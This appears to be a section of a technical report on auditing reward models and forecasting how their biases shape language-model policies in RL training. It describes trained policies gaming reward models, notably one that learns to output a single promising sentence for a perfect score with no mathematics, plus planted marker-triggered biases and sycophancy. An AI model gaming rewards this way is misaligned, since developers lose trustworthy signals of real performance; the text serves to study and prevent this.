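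Best-of-N sampling also lets an auditor who has the policy but lacks the means to train it preview the effects of training, and it takes little compute. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a value for β.

### Forecasts from the starting frequency

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts that the company used while training an open-weight language model. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a share p of the responses show some behaviour, the forecast is

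rate of change in the log odds of the behaviour ≈ 2 k a p(1 − p)

where a is the behaviour's advantage, the gap in reward between responses with and without it, in standard deviations of the rewards within a group. The constant k depends on the training recipe. Reflection AI estimated it once from a completed run, and measured p and a before training from a few dozen groups of scored responses.

This equation and the covariance result give the same direction of change but different speeds. Under the covariance result, light training shifts the log odds of a behaviour by about the reward gap divided by β, however common the behaviour is. Under Reflection AI's equation, a behaviour found in 2% of responses gains log odds about 13 times more slowly than one found in 50%, because GRPO samples fewer examples of it. Reflection AI's equation is probably the better guide to a run that stops early,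 because it describes progress towards the optimum for a given β, while the covariance result describes the optimum itself. The equation also implies that a rewarded habit can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, which might be what happened with OpenAI's goblins.

A related equation uses the standard deviation of rewards within a group to predict how fast the reward itself rises. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gain in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gain. The best reward the starting model could reach in several attempts predicted the gain less well, with a correlation of 0.46. The 0.79 correlation is good evidence that the spread of rewards among a policy's responses determines how much training can raise those rewards, but it doesn't measure how well a particular behaviour can be forecast. Reflection AI reports that the first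 equation predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but the company doesn't give an overall accuracy. It used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes against unnecessary Markdown and heavily templated responses.

The advantage a includes the reward for anything that tends to accompany the behaviour, so it is not an effective weight. It is suitable for forecasting but not for deciding which quality to penalise.

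### How much of a known bias reaches the policy

Researchers can measure the effect by planting a bias in a reward model and looking for it in the policy. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) did this to test whether outsiders could detect that a company had trained on users' private documents. They put a marker in 1% of the documents and biased the feedback to favour responses with an odd pattern, such as a string of emoji, whenever the marker was present. They then trained reward models on this feedback and used those reward models to train small language models.

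When the marker was present, the reward models scored a response with the pattern 0.48 higher on one dataset and 0.53 higher on the other. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern by only 0.08 and 0.12, making the pattern about 8% and 13% more likely. These log-probability increases are 17% and 23% of the reward increases, which Chen and colleagues describe as the share of the reward model's signal that the policy reflects.

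Those percentages shouldn't be used to forecast other training runs. Each is a log-probability divided by a reward, so doubling every score would halve it. Comparing the policies with the optimal policy is more meaningful. For the optimal policy, the change in log-probability would be very roughly the reward difference divided by β. With β at 0.04, the larger of the two values in the published settings, a reward difference of 0.48 would produce a change of about 12. The actual change was less than 1% of that. The comparison is loose, because the rewards apply to whole responses and the log-probabilities only to the pattern, but these policies clearly stopped far short of the optimum.

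The results also varied between runs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without documents, the test detected 67% of the policies trained with documents on one dataset and 60% on the other. Each run had its own reward model, so some of this variation may come from differences in the bias. Even so, an auditor who correctly measures a small weight should expect some policies to show no sign of it.

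The choice of pattern also mattered. When the starting model almost never wrote the chosen symbols, the algorithm had nothing to reinforce, so the researchers had to add strong instructions to make the pattern appear early in training. Reflection AI's equation predicts this lack of reinforcement when p is close to zero.

### Do audits identify the reward models that train badly?

Zang and colleagues compared reward models instead of qualities. From their audit of 26 models on chat prompts, they took the five with the lowest risk scores and five with high ones. They used each reward model to train two policies from the same version of Llama 3 8B with PPO, another standard algorithm. One policy trained on clean prompts, while the other trained on prompts with the audited disturbances, such as typing errors, and was instructed to write in the audited styles, such as Markdown or another language.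 GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses and was instructed to ignore style, format and language.

The higher a reward model's risk score, the less often its second policy won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes inflates this figure. If all five low-risk models had beaten all five high-risk ones, and the order within each group had been random, the correlation would still have averaged −0.76. An average correlation of about −0.5 within each group would bring it to −0.881, which could easily happen by chance with only five models per group. The experiment therefore supports using an audit to separate good reward models from bad ones, but provides little evidence about the 16 models that the researchers left out.

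The conditions also made a strong result more likely, because the audit and the training used the same chat data and the second policies were told to produce the styles the audit had tested. Since the risk scores measure lost confidence rather than effective weights, they can't predict which quality a policy will exaggerate. A direct test would estimate the weights of perhaps 20 qualities by editing responses, calculate S from the starting policy, train the policy, and compare the predicted shifts with the actual ones. Neither Zang and colleagues nor Reflection AI reports such a test.

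### Weaknesses that appear only in training

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the whole response. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined two families of these models, Skywork and Qwen. They first perturbed solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a policy on the models' scores.

GPT-4o rephrased the solutions, lengthened or shortened them, or reordered the text within steps, while preserving the reasoning. These edits changed the average score by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor would reasonably have concluded that style had almost no weight.

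The researchers then used GRPO to train a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. With a Skywork model as the reward, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. To find out what had earned the higher scores, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems:

| Solutions | Average score |
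|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The same kind of edit had lowered scores by only 0.02 on average in the perturbation experiment. Training had apparently taught the policy to use wording that this reward model favoured and that ordinary solutions seldom contained. Model size may explain part of the difference. The perturbation experiment used a Skywork model with seven billion parameters, but training used one with 1.5 billion, which may have been more sensitive to style from the start. GPT-4o may also have altered the content of confused solutions when it rephrased them.

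With the Qwen model as the reward, the policy learned within 100 steps to write only one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. It earned a perfect score because this reward model penalizes mistakes, and a response with no mathematics contains none. The perturbations had hinted at this weakness, since deleting the question lowered Qwen's average score by only 0.07, which meant the score depended little on whether a solution answered the question. But every perturbed response was still a full solution, so the perturbations had not tested a response with no mathematics.

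The starting policy almost never solved an AIME problem, so accuracy hardly varied among its responses. With so little variance, the covariance result predicts almost no improvement in accuracy, however heavily the reward model weights it. Failure on AIME problems therefore doesn't show that either reward model would fail on easier ones. Before training, an auditor should check that the policy sometimes does what its developers want it to learn.

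### Correcting one bias can enlarge another

When an audit finds an excessive weight, the obvious repair is to subtract the excess from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the example with the rare persuasive responses, the penalty is 0.46 for each agreeing response when β is 1. An auditor who looked only at average scores would have seen no need for a penalty. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

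*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that repairing a reward by removing one quality from it can redirect optimisation towards other qualities correlated with the one removed. The covariance result shows how this can happen even if the other weights stay the same.

Suppose a reward model has a weight of 0.5 on length and 0.3 on confident wording, with both measured in standard deviations. Hedging takes words, so in the policy's responses the two have a covariance of −0.3. With β at 1:

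| | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.41 | 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Weight on length removed | −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09 | 0.30 |

The repair stops responses from getting longer but doubles the increase in confidence. The reward for length had limited that increase because longer responses tended to contain more hedging.

The paper's main experiment shows a similar pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each penalty.

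| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused the damage but weaker evidence of how. Shorter answers may give the model less text in which to work out a fact, in which case brevity itself caused some of the lost accuracy. The researchers also chose fixed penalties instead of first estimating the reward model's own weight on length, so the penalties may have been much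 larger than needed to cancel it. Estimating that weight from perturbations would give developers a better starting point for setting a penalty.

Substitution doesn't affect every correlated quality equally. In the training experiment, a length penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy. An increase was plausible because, in 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict, those that endorsed the writer's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average. The training prompts were different, and the covariance between length and sycophancy may have been too.

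### Why a benchmark can't certify a repair

The effect of repairing a reward model depends on the policy's responses, which a fixed set of test responses doesn't represent. In the last invented example, if length and confidence had no covariance, removing the weight on length would leave the change in confidence at 0.30. The reward model, the repair and any benchmark scores would be the same with or without that covariance.

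*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this point. With the reward model, the correction, the test data and β fixed, the starting policy can determine whether training produces a clean success, an improvement with side effects, a harmful shift to another bias, or an overcorrection. No score computed from the test data can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true value of every response.

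A correction can also reduce a bias on average but fail on the comparisons that training uses. The researchers re-examined a published method for removing length bias. On pooled responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the method cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models all favoured shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, the method made those four models favour longer responses more than before. Training depends on differences between responses to the same prompt, so an auditor should check a correction within prompts and on each type of prompt separately.

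The paper also proves that a developer can distinguish the outcomes by comparing the policies trained on the original and corrected rewards, measuring both the other unwanted qualities and the true value of the responses. None of the 30 published repairs it surveys comes with all of this evidence. The paper recommends best-of-N sampling or short training runs with at least two starting policies, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. An auditor who has already estimated weights for a longer list of qualities can track all of them.

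### Measuring again as the policy changes

Weights need re-estimating during training even if the reward stays the same. The covariance result can be applied in small steps, but each step requires the covariances of the current policy. A behaviour found in 10% of responses has a variance of 0.09. Once it reaches 50%, its variance is 0.25, so the same weight increases its share almost three times as fast. At 95%, the variance is only 0.05 and the share can't rise much further.

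The effective weights change too. If extra words stop raising the score at 400, estimates from 300-word responses would correctly predict that a policy will start writing more, but wrongly predict that it will continue past 400. Underestimating a quality's effect is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, rephrasing mattered far more for the trained policy's solutions than it had for ordinary ones, and the Qwen-trained policy ended up producing a kind of response that the perturbations had not covered.

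A developer can catch such changes by saving the policy at intervals and sampling new responses to the same prompts. At each point, an auditor can recalculate S, repeat the most important edits on the new responses, and compare the shift in each quality with the forecast. The auditor can also check the total reward. If it has risen by 2.0 since the last measurement, but the changes in the listed qualities, each multiplied by its weight, add up to only 0.7, the other 1.3 must come from changed weights or an unlisted quality. The auditor should search the new responses for such a quality before training continues.
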